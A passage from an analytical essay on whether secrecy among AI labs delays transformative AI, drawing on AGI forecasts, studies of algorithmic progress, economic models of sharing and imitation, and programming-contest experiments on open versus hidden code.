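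In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thought AGI was one or two breakthroughs away, according to the podcast summary *Demis Hassabis* (2026). By May he put the odds that one or two were still needed at 50/50. *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a set of notes in Chinese on two of his interviews, records that he was almost certain the main parts of current systems would belong to the final AGI design. The unsolved problems he listed were continual learning (learning new things after training has ended), reasoning over long stretches of work, and memory. In October he shortened his forecast for AGI to two to three years, Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

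If Hassabis's odds from May are right, secrecy can't delay transformative AI by much. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no idea is missing, a 25% chance that one is, and a 25% chance that two are and must be found in sequence. In a field that would find one idea a year, two equal sealed labs lose time only if two ideas are missing, and the delay is then six months. Averaged over all three cases, the delay is about six weeks.

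In early 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Forbes that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" and added, "I don't think we need a big one" (quoted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*). In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and its executives suggested that AGI might have arrived (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). On that view there may be nothing left to discover before AGI, though transformative effects could still take longer.

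The effect of secrecy depends heavily on whether the gap consists of two big ideas or many medium ones, even if the total amount of work is the same. Suppose the remaining ideas are sequential and would take a pooled field three years. Splitting the field into two sealed labs adds nine months if there are two ideas and two and a quarter years if there are twenty, because labs repeat more of each other's work over a long chain. However, smaller ideas are probably easier to guess or overhear, which would narrow the difference somewhat.

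Others still expect a major change of method. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) is a September interview with three researchers about AI that improves itself. One of them, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten, worried that further progress might require a new underlying method that current AI could not help to invent. According to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill distinguished research with a measurable target, which AI can take over, from open-ended science, where nobody can state the target in advance. His example of open-ended science was the decision to train a system to predict the next word of large amounts of text at a time when DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games. Another guest, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, thought that within three or four years AI might outdo the best human experts at all the thinking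 people do on computers.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), believes large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He too considers continual learning a missing piece, but he calls catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable" with methods he has helped develop. If he is right, one of the ideas on Hassabis's list already exists but the field hasn't adopted it yet.

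The number of missing ideas can also depend on the route. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four ways AI might progress from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves itself. Only the second needs a new paradigm by definition. If any one route is enough, *k* should count only the ideas missing from the route that finishes first, and it could be zero even if another route lacks five ideas.

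Ideas may also be getting scarcer relative to the other things research needs. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models very different in kind, so a good idea could become worth much more than good execution. That would bring AI research closer to the fixed-rate model, in which only finding ideas takes time.

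### Whether progress comes in discrete ideas

All of this assumes that progress consists of separate ideas that can be counted, but charts usually show performance rising steadily from year to year. O'Neill compared this with Moore's law, the long and regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which depended on many separate inventions. He saw the same pattern within training, where a model's success rate on a single task may jump from 0.5% to 90%, but the average over dozens of tasks rises gradually.

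Algorithmic progress is improvement in what developers can achieve with a given amount of computation. Anson Ho and others estimated that it made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) directly investigated which inventions had produced this gain and what each contributed.

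They first swapped out the newer components of a small modern language model, such as the method for tracking word order, to see how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most components saved less than half the computation. Going from an LSTM to a modern model with all the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

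Next they trained LSTMs and *Transformers*, the design that replaced LSTMs after 2017, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, and when they extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2023, two changes accounted for most of the gain in efficiency. Moving from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times as efficient, and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text multiplied efficiency by a further 3.7. The other changes they included multiplied it by about 2.6, bringing the total gain to a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two large changes make up 88% of the total, and the Transformer alone makes up 72%.

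Gundlach and colleagues concluded that progress is "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with rare changes of design between long periods of refinement. Their results are fairly good evidence that a few ideas matter far more than the rest, but weaker evidence of how much more, because their largest models had about 29 million parameters and the figures for 2023 are extrapolations to far larger training runs. Their total is also lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, which might be due to better training data or many small improvements they did not test. They left out reinforcement learning, everything after 2023, and techniques that make a model more useful without reducing the compute needed to train it.

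An invention can also bring a large gain in efficiency without being a key idea, which has to be indispensable. Without the Transformer, researchers might have improved the LSTM or found a third design that did nearly as well. The Transformer also combined older parts in a new way, including attention, which translation systems already used, so one could reasonably count it as one idea or several.

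Hassabis's forecast is demanding if big ideas keep arriving at the historical rate of two in about eleven years. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* made a similar objection to his earlier forecast of three to five years, saying that his list of missing breakthroughs seemed too long for that timeline. At the historical rate, the chance of two more big ideas within three years is about 10%. For a 50% chance, they would have to arrive about three times as fast. That is possible, since the field now has many more researchers and much more computing power than it had for most of those eleven years. Hassabis also gives even odds that no further breakthrough is needed, and the historical rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two events.

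The second of the two changes shows that sharing can also spread mistakes. The rule for dividing computation first appeared in a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI. It recommended too little training text, partly because the experiments behind it were small. Because the rule was public, another lab could check it, and a DeepMind team published a corrected version in 2022. Developers who followed the first rule wasted computation on models that were too large for their training text, though Gundlach and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many did.

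Even if progress consisted of countless small gains, secrecy could still delay it. Suppose transformative AI requires a certain total improvement, and any mixture of small gains will do. If two equal sealed labs keep finding the same improvements, the field takes almost twice as long as it would with sharing, just as it does over a very long chain of ideas. If the gains do not build on one another, leaks limit the delay to at most *L* years, as they do for parallel ideas, because each lab always has at least what the whole field had *L* years earlier. If each gain depends on the last, a leak that takes longer than a typical step is nearly useless.

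### Pooling secrets near the end

In a short forum comment, *A small observation about the AI arms race*, Kaarel imagines that most leading labs have stopped publishing and guard their findings well. Each lab might then know things the others do not, and their combined knowledge might be enough to train much more capable models than any one of them could. If the labs decided to cooperate once AGI seemed close, capabilities could rise much faster than outsiders expected. Kaarel presents this as plausible but does not estimate how large the effect would be.

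In the fixed-rate model, suppose the ten researchers are split into two sealed labs of five, with five parallel ideas missing. After ten years, each lab has found about 3.2 of the ideas on average, and the two labs together have found about 4.3. There is a 48% chance that the labs hold all five ideas between them, and a 19% chance that at least one lab has all five and has already succeeded. That leaves a 29% chance that neither has succeeded but that they would as soon as they shared their ideas.

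If the closed labs agreed to merge in year ten, the average wait would fall from 16.4 years to 12.5. Open development from the start would take 11.4 years, so the late merger would recover nearly four of the five years that secrecy adds. It recovers so much because, with parallel ideas, the closed labs together make the same discoveries as an open field would, but hold them separately until they merge.

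With sequential ideas, the merger produces no jump in progress. The lagging lab knows nothing that the leader doesn't, so the merged lab starts exactly where the leader was. It then moves faster because twice as many people are working from the same point, but it cannot recover the years the two labs spent repeating each other's steps.

A real merger would probably bring less than the parallel version predicts. The components that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a combined gain of 7.9, though their separate gains multiplied to 21.7. Two labs that had each privately made training three times as efficient might therefore gain well under ninefold by combining their methods. Some of their secrets would be the same trick under different names. Engineers would also need time to make the methods work together and to train a new model with them.

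Leaks also make the jump smaller. If every idea reaches rival labs within six months, the labs' knowledge can differ only by what each has found in the last six months, so they have little to pool. Kaarel's scenario therefore requires labs to keep their ideas secret for a long time and then agree to share them.

If labs might pool their secrets late, the best single lab is an unreliable measure of how far the field has come. Extrapolating from that lab's results assumes that the labs will stay separate. If they might merge, a forecaster has to estimate how likely a merger is and how much the labs' secrets overlap, which outsiders are badly placed to judge. The forecaster should also give more weight to a sudden advance, because under secrecy the first public sign that the labs jointly had everything they needed could be the finished system.

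## Models of incentives: who invests and who shares

The fixed-rate model takes the number of researchers and their willingness to share as given. Real firms choose how much research to pay for and how much of it to publish, and openness can change both choices. In the earlier example of two equal sealed labs and five sequential ideas, openness loses its advantage if it drives away about a third of the researchers. If the field finds one idea a year and ideas would have leaked within six months anyway, openness loses its advantage when it drives away only a sixth.

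### Secrecy as a way to pay for research

The argument that secrecy speeds up research goes back to the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. Competitors who can copy an idea push prices down towards the cost of production, so the firm that found it may never earn back what the research cost.

Suppose a firm can spend $100 million on a project that has an even chance of producing an invention. If the firm keeps all of the invention's value, the project is profitable on average when that value is above $200 million. If copying leaves the firm with 40% of the value, the threshold rises to $500 million. Firms then won't fund inventions worth between $200 million and $500 million, even though their expected value exceeds the project's cost.

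Bostrom gave several reasons why an open field would still do some research. Copying takes time, so whoever makes a discovery has a short monopoly even if they publish at once. Firms also need their own researchers to understand what others publish, an ability economists call *absorptive capacity*. Some firms own something that a new idea makes more valuable, as when a software company gives away its program and sells technical support. And researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a secretive lab may struggle to hire the best young ones.

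Bostrom could not say whether these incentives and the savings from less duplication would make up for the lost profits. He therefore reached an ambiguous verdict on a general rule of openness and a more favourable one on a single open developer.

### Free research that crowds out paid research

A single open developer can still reduce its rivals' investment by giving away things they sell. *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul 2002), an early version of the 2003 paper that Bostrom cited, models an economy in which philanthropists invent new products and let anyone make them. Firms also invent products, but sell them at a markup. Each new product, whoever invents it, makes the next one cheaper to invent. But the philanthropists' products are cheaper to buy, so customers spend less on the firms' products, profits fall and firms hire fewer inventors.

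Adding philanthropists always raises growth at first. In the long run, it lowers growth if firms' markups over cost are below about 70%, the range Saint-Paul considered realistic. At higher markups, the private sector may be profitable enough for growth to rise.

If transformative AI arrives within a few decades, the early gain could matter more than the later loss. Saint-Paul's numerical example has a markup of 43% and growth of 1% a year without philanthropy. His equations imply that adding a small number of philanthropists would raise growth for about 17 years, and that for about 34 years the economy would have more inventions in total than without them. But free products gain market share faster when the industry grows faster, and AI is growing much faster than 1% a year, so the loss could come much sooner.

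The model fits some kinds of openness better than others. A lab that gives away a finished chatbot competes directly with labs that sell one, while publishing a better training method mostly lowers rivals' costs. Saint-Paul also assumed that paid inventions help later inventors as much as free ones do, so the model leaves out the main drawback of secrecy.

### Imitation when each invention builds on the last

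Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, argued that imitation can speed up progress when innovation is both sequential and *complementary*, meaning that firms take different approaches and are more likely to succeed between them than any one of them alone. The thresholds in the following example come from the formulas in their two-firm model.

Each firm has a 50% chance of making the next invention if it does research. If both do research, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. Research costs a firm $100 million with probability 20% and otherwise costs nothing. A firm knows its own cost but not its rival's. Without patents, either firm can copy any invention, and competition leaves each with 40% of the invention's value.

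If one firm is already working on a single invention, a second firm joining raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. The second firm gets 40% of a successful invention's value whether or not it joins, so spending $100 million to join makes sense only if the invention is worth at least $1 billion. If it is worth less, a firm with high costs waits and copies.

In a series of inventions, each success also makes the next one possible. If each invention is worth $300 million, a firm's share of the next one is worth $120 million, and its share of everything that may follow is worth another $280 million on average. Raising the chance of getting this $400 million by 25 percentage points is worth exactly $100 million, so the threshold falls from $1 billion to $300 million.

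If the first inventor gets a patent broad enough to block the next step, it can sell its rival a licence, but it does not know the rival's costs. To keep a high-cost rival in the race, it has to cut the fee by $100 million, and it must offer the same cut to a rival whose research is free. The lower fee makes a difference only in the 20% of cases where the rival's costs are high, so it raises the chance of the next invention by an average of five percentage points. The cut is worthwhile only if each invention is worth more than $620 million.

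| Value of each invention | Chance of the next one, imitation allowed | Chance of the next one, patents |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 64% | 70% |
| $400 million | 75% | 70% |
| $800 million | 75% | 75% |

In the model, a failure ends the series. At $400 million, the first invention leads on average to three more if firms may imitate and to 2.3 more if they hold patents. At $200 million, patents lead to more inventions, because a firm with high costs does no research without them.

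The result also depends on how much profit firms keep when others imitate them. If each firm kept less than about 19% of an invention's value, innovation in this example would never be slower with patents, whatever the invention was worth. Bessen and Maskin assume that imitators need specialised skills or equipment, which limits their number. They agree that inventors would need some protection if anyone could copy an invention immediately and for free.

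Their evidence comes from American software. Courts greatly strengthened software patents in the 1980s and 1990s, and the firms that acquired most of these patents then reduced their research spending relative to sales. This is hard to explain if stronger protection always encourages research, though other things were changing in the industry at the time.

Bessen and Maskin set aside inventions that firms can protect by secrecy. Secrecy differs from a patent because a rival that rediscovers a secret can use it freely, but cannot learn from it before then. If nobody rediscovered or leaked anything, the first inventor would have to continue alone and, in the example, would make only one more invention on average instead of three. Their argument suggests that secrecy reduces innovation when rivals have different strengths and ideas are hard to rediscover.

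### Why a firm might share voluntarily

An inventor can gain from being copied if the imitator is likely enough to make the next advance. In Bessen and Maskin's model, this happens only if competition destroys little of the profit and the two firms take different enough approaches. They give the example of Apple, which ran newspaper advertisements reading "Welcome, IBM. Seriously." when IBM released its first personal computer in 1981.

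Saint-Paul (2003), in *Information sharing and cumulative innovation in business networks*, found a similar result for any number of firms. Each firm makes advances at a constant average rate, as in the fixed-rate model, and decides whether to release each one. A firm that withholds an advance earns more for a while, but its rivals keep looking for that advance instead of working on the next step.

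Suppose that each firm makes one advance every ten years on average, that an advance everyone shares raises everyone's profits by 10%, and that firms discount future profits at 10% a year. With five firms, sharing can last only if a firm would earn at most 80% more by keeping an advance private than by releasing it. With two firms, the limit is 12.5%, because only one rival can build on what the firm releases. An AI lab with a clearly better model might win most of the market, and would then earn far more by keeping the advance private.

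Firms may also fail to share even when sharing would benefit them all. A firm that expects the others to keep their advances secret has no reason to release its own, so universal secrecy is always a stable outcome.

When firms in Saint-Paul's model can choose how much research to do, sharing makes each firm's research more valuable to the others. A firm that expects its rivals to improve quickly on its advances has more reason to make those advances. This is the opposite of the effect Schumpeter and Arrow worried about, and it depends on firms sharing with each other.

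### Credit, contracts and the last stage

Academic scientists share most of their results without being paid for them. In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, Heesen explains this by the credit they get for being first. In Heesen's model, several scientists race through the stages of a project, and the time each stage takes is exponentially distributed, as in the fixed-rate model. A scientist who finishes a stage can either publish it, which earns credit but lets everyone else start on the next stage, or keep it secret and get a head start on the next stage.

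A companion paper, *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (Heesen 2017), shows that if credit is proportional to difficulty, the only stable outcome is for everyone to publish each stage as soon as they finish it. An example with two equally able labs and two equally hard stages shows why. Suppose lab A finishes the first stage, and lab B publishes whatever it finds.

If lab A publishes its first-stage result, it gets the reward for that stage and has an even chance of winning the second. If A keeps the result secret, there is an even chance that it finishes the second stage before lab B finishes the first and collects both rewards. Otherwise, B publishes the first stage and takes that reward, and the two labs race for the second on equal terms.

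| Reward for stage one | Reward for stage two | A's expected reward if it publishes | If it keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 90 | 55 | 72.5 |

A lab does better by publishing as long as the last stage carries less than two-thirds of the total reward. If the stages are rewarded equally, a lab that doesn't publish risks losing credit it was certain to get by publishing. If the last stage is worth nine times as much as the first, the head start a lab gains by not publishing is worth more than the credit.

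The main objection to applying Heesen's result to AI is that most of the money probably comes at the end, when a developer has a system that can do valuable work. That would be especially true if one final insight produced a large jump in ability. AI labs do gain something along the way, since a well-received paper attracts staff and investors. They also sell intermediate models, but that does not encourage them to publish, because customers pay for the product whether or not the lab explains how it works.

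The philosopher Michael Strevens explained sharing differently. According to Heesen, Strevens argued that scientists should be willing to sign a contract requiring everyone to share, although each would do better individually by withholding information. In Strevens's model, sharing information makes every research group more likely to reach the discovery eventually, without changing any group's chance of winning the race. Everyone therefore gains from the contract, but someone has to enforce it.

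The argument fails if sharing helps some groups more than others, because those that expect to lose ground will refuse to sign. This happens in the fixed-rate model. With five sequential ideas missing and two sealed labs, a lab with 60% of the researchers wins 73% of the time, but it would win only 60% of the time if both labs shared everything. Secrecy would make the average wait 47% longer, but the larger lab would have to be quite impatient for that to persuade it to sign. Labs that overestimate their own chances, as the founders of ambitious companies often do, would be even less willing.

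A contract to share only safety research would be easier to agree on, because sharing it should have little effect on who wins. If labs shared safety research but kept their methods for building more capable systems secret, transformative AI would probably arrive later than under full openness.

### Hidden dead ends

Firms have even less reason to publish their failures. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) points out that firms tend to announce achievements, which help their reputation and share price, and keep failed experiments private. So a field that looks open from its published papers may still be closed about what did not work.

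*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) estimates how much is lost when firms keep dead ends secret. In its model, two firms start on a risky project that may be a dead end. A firm that discovers this switches to a safer, less valuable project without telling its rival, which keeps working on the dead end. If the firm told its rival, the rival would switch too and compete for the safer project.

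They chose numbers to resemble drug development, assuming that one risky project in six can succeed. For each successful risky drug, the two firms together spend 14.9 years on risky projects, but would need only 11 if they shared their results. Sharing would also reduce the average cost per drug from $499 million to $382 million. A firm that keeps working on a project its rival already knows is hopeless wastes 9.5 to 11.5 months on average.

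Secrecy can also make firms give up too early. The weaker firm hears nothing from its rival and starts to suspect that the rival has found a dead end and moved on. After three years without news, the weaker firm leaves the risky project, even though the project may still be good. This happens in nearly 12% of cases.

Altogether, secrecy costs the two firms 12% to 13% of the value of their research. The loss is about 12% even if the safer project would earn a profit of only one dollar, because that is enough to make a firm hide a dead end. In that case, if firms had to pay each other 50 cents or less for reporting a dead end, through an intermediary that could check the report, neither would have a reason to hide it, and they would save $19.3 million. The payments have to be larger when the safer project is worth more.

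In the fixed-rate model, secrecy causes no delay when only one key idea is missing, because there are no dead ends on which researchers could waste time. In Akcigit and Liu's example, hidden dead ends raise the work firms need for each success by 35%. The figure for AI could be higher or lower, depending on how often promising approaches fail and how long it takes to find out.

### Released models and the return on training another

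Releasing a model's weights may reduce what other developers can earn by training a better one. Customers will not pay much for a commercial model if a free one is nearly as good. If the best free model is worth $1 a day to a customer and a company's model is worth $3, the company can charge at most $2 a day.

Suppose the company is considering an upgrade to a model worth $5. The free model does not affect this decision as long as it stays worse than the company's current model, because the upgrade adds the same $2 a day to what the company can charge. But if the company expects a free model worth $4 to appear halfway through the year, the upgrade is worth less. It still adds $2 a day in the first half, but only $1 a day in the second, when the company could charge $1 with the upgrade and nothing without it. The average gain falls from $2 a day to $1.50, so some upgrades that would have paid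 for themselves no longer do.

The calculation assumes that only one company sells models and that free models do not make its research cheaper. But a released model can help a company train its own, which would work against the calculated effect. The calculation also covers only the profit motive. A government would care much less about lost sales, and one that had given up on catching the leaders might start spending again if a free model brought its researchers close to them. A company that wants the prestige of having the best open model may release its next one sooner when a rival overtakes it.

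Investors may also be slow to react to poor returns. People who start AI companies tend to be unusually confident that they will succeed, so it could take years for those returns to reduce spending on training. In the meantime, competition from free models could make the companies hurry. The calculation is therefore a better guide to long-term spending than to how companies respond to the next release.

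### Knowing how far a rival has got

Rivals also learn from a lab's publications how much progress it has made. This can change how fast they work, even if they learn no techniques.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that finds evidence that its AI is dangerous. A public warning helps others defend themselves, but it also gives a rival reason to think the lab is ahead, since advanced projects are more likely to turn up dangerous abilities. The rival then decides whether to speed up. Labs that really are ahead lose more if it does, so they are less willing to warn.

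Suppose that 60% of the labs with such evidence are well ahead, and that a rival speeds up only if it sees at least a 40% chance that the lab giving the warning is well ahead. If every lab had to report, the rival would speed up after every warning. Now suppose that reporting is voluntary, that a rival's speeding up harms a lab that is well ahead three times as much as it harms another lab, and that the benefit of giving a warning is 2.3 times the smaller harm. Labs that are well ahead then report less than half as often as the others and make up only 40% of those that report, and the rival speeds up after half the warnings.

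Doubling the benefit, for example with a subsidy, would double the number of warnings and make the rival speed up after every one. The rival would speed up four times as often, although advanced labs would still make up 40% of those reporting.

This depends on the rival having a chance to catch up. If the lead is too large, news of it discourages the rival instead, and Ding cites other work from 2026 on firms that announce progress to discourage rivals. As evidence that AI companies respond to news of others' progress, Ding cites OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is only one case, and it concerned a mathematical problem rather than a whole research programme.

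An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) gives a similar result. In it, developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. The danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to give up safety. The model does not include calendar time, so it cannot be used to estimate how much sooner anyone would finish.

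Knowing what a rival is doing can also help firms slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms whose research may cause a disaster that destroys both businesses. Early on, each firm prefers to continue regardless of what the other does. Once the risk is high enough compared with the extra profit, each would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the point where a further advance would raise a firm's profits by a smaller percentage than the chance of disaster it adds, even if the rival stood still. If firms learn too slowly that the other has stopped, stopping is risky, and both may continue until disaster occurs.

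Faster news about a rival does not always help. When news is quick, a firm that is only moderately confident that its rival is rational may be tempted to keep going until it sees the rival stop. If both firms do this, neither stops first. The problem disappears if news travels even faster.

Both firms in this model advance at the same constant speed until they stop. Transparency therefore cannot change when they reach anything before the stopping point, but it can determine whether they go beyond it. If transformative AI lay beyond that point, the firms' ability to see each other stop could delay it indefinitely.

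*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers firms that agree to slow down rather than stop. Each firm's internal systems stay hidden until it deploys them. The longer they stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. Secrecy about progress could therefore bring transformative AI sooner, even though secrecy about ideas delays it in the basic model.

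A lab can be open about its systems' capabilities or its training methods without being open about both. It could let outsiders test its unreleased systems and publish the scores while keeping its training methods private. Rivals could then see whether it was keeping to an agreed pace without learning how to go faster themselves. A research paper that describes a new method and reports its results usually gives rivals both kinds of information.

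## Contests and experiments that switch sharing on and off

Contest organisers and experimenters can compare open and closed research on a small scale, although nobody can run the whole of AI research both ways. They set a task, decide who may see whose work, and measure the results. The tasks last hours or weeks instead of decades, but they show how people search when they can copy each other, which modellers had to assume.

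### Programming contests with a hidden phase

Between 1998 and 2012 the software company MathWorks ran a series of week-long programming contests. Winners gained recognition and perhaps a T-shirt. Nobody could solve the problems exactly in the time available, so entries could always be improved. The organisers usually published an entry's code once they had scored it, and anyone could copy it.

Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, analysed 47,967 entries to 19 of these contests, which had an average of 120 participants each. The best solution in a contest typically ended up 40 times better than the first. Half of all entries were nearly identical to the leading one. Among entries that took the lead, small changes to the previous leader ("tweaks") outnumbered very different solutions ("leaps") by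 16 to 1. Most leaps failed, often badly, but a successful leap improved the score about eleven times as much as a successful tweak, so leaps still accounted for roughly two-fifths of the total improvement.

Copying combined the work of many people. An entry typically drew directly on about three earlier ones, but its lines of code originally came from 49 different entries. The successful entries contained code from 19 contestants on average.

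In the first six contests, all entries were visible from the start. From 2004, the organisers hid them for the first two days. Yian Yin and Dashun Wang used this change in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* to estimate the effect of sharing. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records (entries that beat every earlier entry) as closed phases of the same length. They found a difference both when comparing the hidden days with the opening days of the earlier contests and when comparing hidden and open days within the same contest.

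The organisers hid scores as well as other people's code. According to Miu and colleagues, contestants could not see the scores of their own entries on the first day, and on the second day they could see only how their own entries ranked. People who can't tell whether a change helped will improve slowly, even if other people's ideas would be no use to them. The figure of 2.3 therefore includes the effect of limited feedback, and sharing alone might have had a smaller effect.

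The comparison within each contest could also be biased in either direction. When the organisers revealed the entries, everyone could combine two days of separate work. That could cause a burst of records, as it does when two closed labs with parallel ideas merge late, and some of those records would have come earlier if the contest had been open from the start. But records usually get harder to set as a contest goes on, which would make the later open phase look worse than it was.

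Counting records also doesn't measure the time taken to reach a fixed goal. Suppose sharing produces more tweaks but no more leaps, so that an open phase has 16 tweaks, a closed phase has about six, and each has one leap. The open phase would have 2.3 times as many records but, with the contests' average gains, would improve the score only 1.6 times as much. If the goal required another leap, the extra tweaks might not bring it any closer.

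### Why records become rarer

Yin and Wang also studied how records accumulate more generally, using 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine areas, including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing.

If every attempt had the same chance of beating the best so far, as in the fixed-rate model, ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many records. If people instead drew solutions at random and learned nothing from earlier ones, the chance of a record on the *n*th attempt would be 1/*n*, so there would be about 7 records in 1,000 attempts and 10 in 10,000. In all nine areas, records accumulated faster than they would with random draws but more slowly than in the fixed-rate model.

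In their model, two kinds of attempt explain this. A solution has many components, each with its own score. In a *radical reset*, the innovator replaces all the components at once with random new ones. In an *incremental refinement*, the innovator keeps the best solution so far and tries new versions of one component until one is better, then moves on to the next component.

A component that nobody has refined yet is easy to improve, because a random replacement has an even chance of being better. If the first replacement fails, the existing version is probably quite good, so the chance on the second try is only one in three. It is one in four on the third, and so on. Half of all components need only one try, but about one in a thousand needs a thousand tries or more. Long searches run into more of these very stubborn components, so the average number of attempts per record rises roughly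 in line with ln *n*, the natural logarithm of the number of attempts. This gives

Records after *n* attempts ≈ *n* / ln *n*

Increasing the number of attempts tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000, therefore produces only 7.5 times as many records. Over a long search, the mix of resets and refinements hardly affects this pattern, as long as some attempts are refinements.

The model also drops the assumption that the expected wait for the next improvement is the same however long people have already waited. If 100 attempts to refine a component have failed, there is about an even chance that the next 100 will all fail too. In the data too, the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer people usually had to wait for the next one. If AI research is like these tasks, a long period without progress is a reason to push forecasts back.

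Secrecy slows this process because only the owner of the best solution can refine it. Yin and Wang tested this with data-science contests in which entrants kept their solutions private. As the number of attempts *n* grew, the current record holder's chance of setting another record fell roughly as 1/ln *n*, while everyone else's fell roughly as 1/*n*. At these rates, between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, the record holder's chance falls by half and everyone else's falls by 99%.

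This suggests that progress in a closed field depends mainly on whoever is ahead. If the leading group is small, most of the field cannot contribute much. But record holders also tend to be better at the task, and would probably set more records than others even if everyone could see everything, so the contest data do not separate the effect of skill from the effect of access.

Yin and Wang expect open AI development to produce advances faster for the same reason. Their AI data cover 10,439 algorithms for 385 tasks, but they did not use the data to compare open developers with closed ones.

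### An experiment with early and late disclosure

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports a controlled experiment that avoids some of the problems with the MathWorks contests. Boudreau and Lakhani recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a programming contest platform, to write an algorithm that compares and labels genetic sequences. The task came from Harvard Medical School, and the platform scored each submission for accuracy and speed.

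They randomly divided the volunteers into three groups of about 245 with similar levels of skill, and gave them two weeks. One group could see all submitted code immediately. Another could not see anyone else's code until the end. The third could see others' code only in the second week. Even while others' code was hidden, volunteers could see everyone's scores, unlike contestants on the first day of the later MathWorks contests.

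| | Code always visible | Visible in week two | Hidden until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 33 | 43 | 46 |
| Submissions | 99 | 236 | 319 |
| Different approaches tried | 19 | 25 | 27 |
| Best score | 100 | 83 | 71 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 94 | 61 | 47 |
| Median score | 11 | 24 | 13 |

People worked less when others could see their code. Fewer took part, and those who did reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14.1 hours in the group with hidden code. In total, the open group worked about half as many hours, if the 60% who answered the question were typical. But it produced a much better algorithm. Its members' scores rose together as they built on the best code available, while scores in the hidden group stayed scattered throughout the two weeks.

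Schumpeter and Arrow worried about this kind of loss of effort. With two sealed labs and five sequential ideas, losing about a third of the effort would cancel the advantage of openness. The loss here was larger, yet the open group still got a better result. One likely reason is that 46 people working alone duplicate far more work than two labs whose members already share with each other. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a few large AI companies would gain from sharing.

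Some of the lost hours may not have mattered either, because people who could read a good solution didn't have to work it out for themselves. Boudreau and Lakhani suggest that some volunteers may have looked at the code and decided not to enter, and others may have submitted less often to keep their work from rivals.

The prizes also differed. In the open group, half the money went to people whose code the winners said they had used, so the top prize for a finished solution was half as large. The experiment cannot show how much of the drop in effort came from the smaller prize and how much from sharing. There was also only one group under each rule, so a single outstanding programmer could have decided which group got the best score. The group with a hidden first week fell between the other two on effort, range of approaches and best score, which is reassuring. But Boudreau and Lakhani warn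 against concluding that early disclosure generally gives better results. They put more weight on the trade-off between effort and reuse.

The group that waited a week to share did not catch up with the one that shared from the start. This is weak evidence, from only one group, that the ideas were sequential rather than parallel, since late sharing recovers most of the lost time when ideas are parallel.

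The experiment measured how good the algorithms were after two weeks, not how long each group took to reach a given score, so it doesn't give a slowdown factor. Two weeks is also too short to show some of the effects of openness on investment. The volunteers gave up a few evenings for a chance at a few hundred dollars. In an industry, lower expected profits could mean that nobody founds a lab or builds its computers.

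### When everyone searches in the same place

In Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment, the open group tried fewer approaches than the hidden one. This did no harm because its members settled on good approaches, but researchers who can all see the same results may also all make the same mistake.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) modelled scientists choosing between an established method and a new one that may be better or worse. They use whichever looks better to them and share the results with the people they are connected to. Nobody learns more about the new method unless somebody uses it, so if everyone sees the same unlucky results, they may all abandon it and never find out that it was better.

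An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the established method works 50% of the time. Ten researchers know that the new method works either 60% or 40% of the time, and each is 55% confident that the rate is 60%. The true rate is 60%. Each researcher tries the new method once a year for as long as they favour it.

If the ten share their results, they all give up after the first year when four or fewer of their ten trials succeed. The chance of this is 17%, and the chance that they ever give up is about 27%. If they work alone, each gives up as soon as they have had more failures than successes. Each has a two-thirds chance of eventually giving up, but the chance that all ten do is only 1.7%. On average, about three of the ten keep using the new method and could eventually convince the others.

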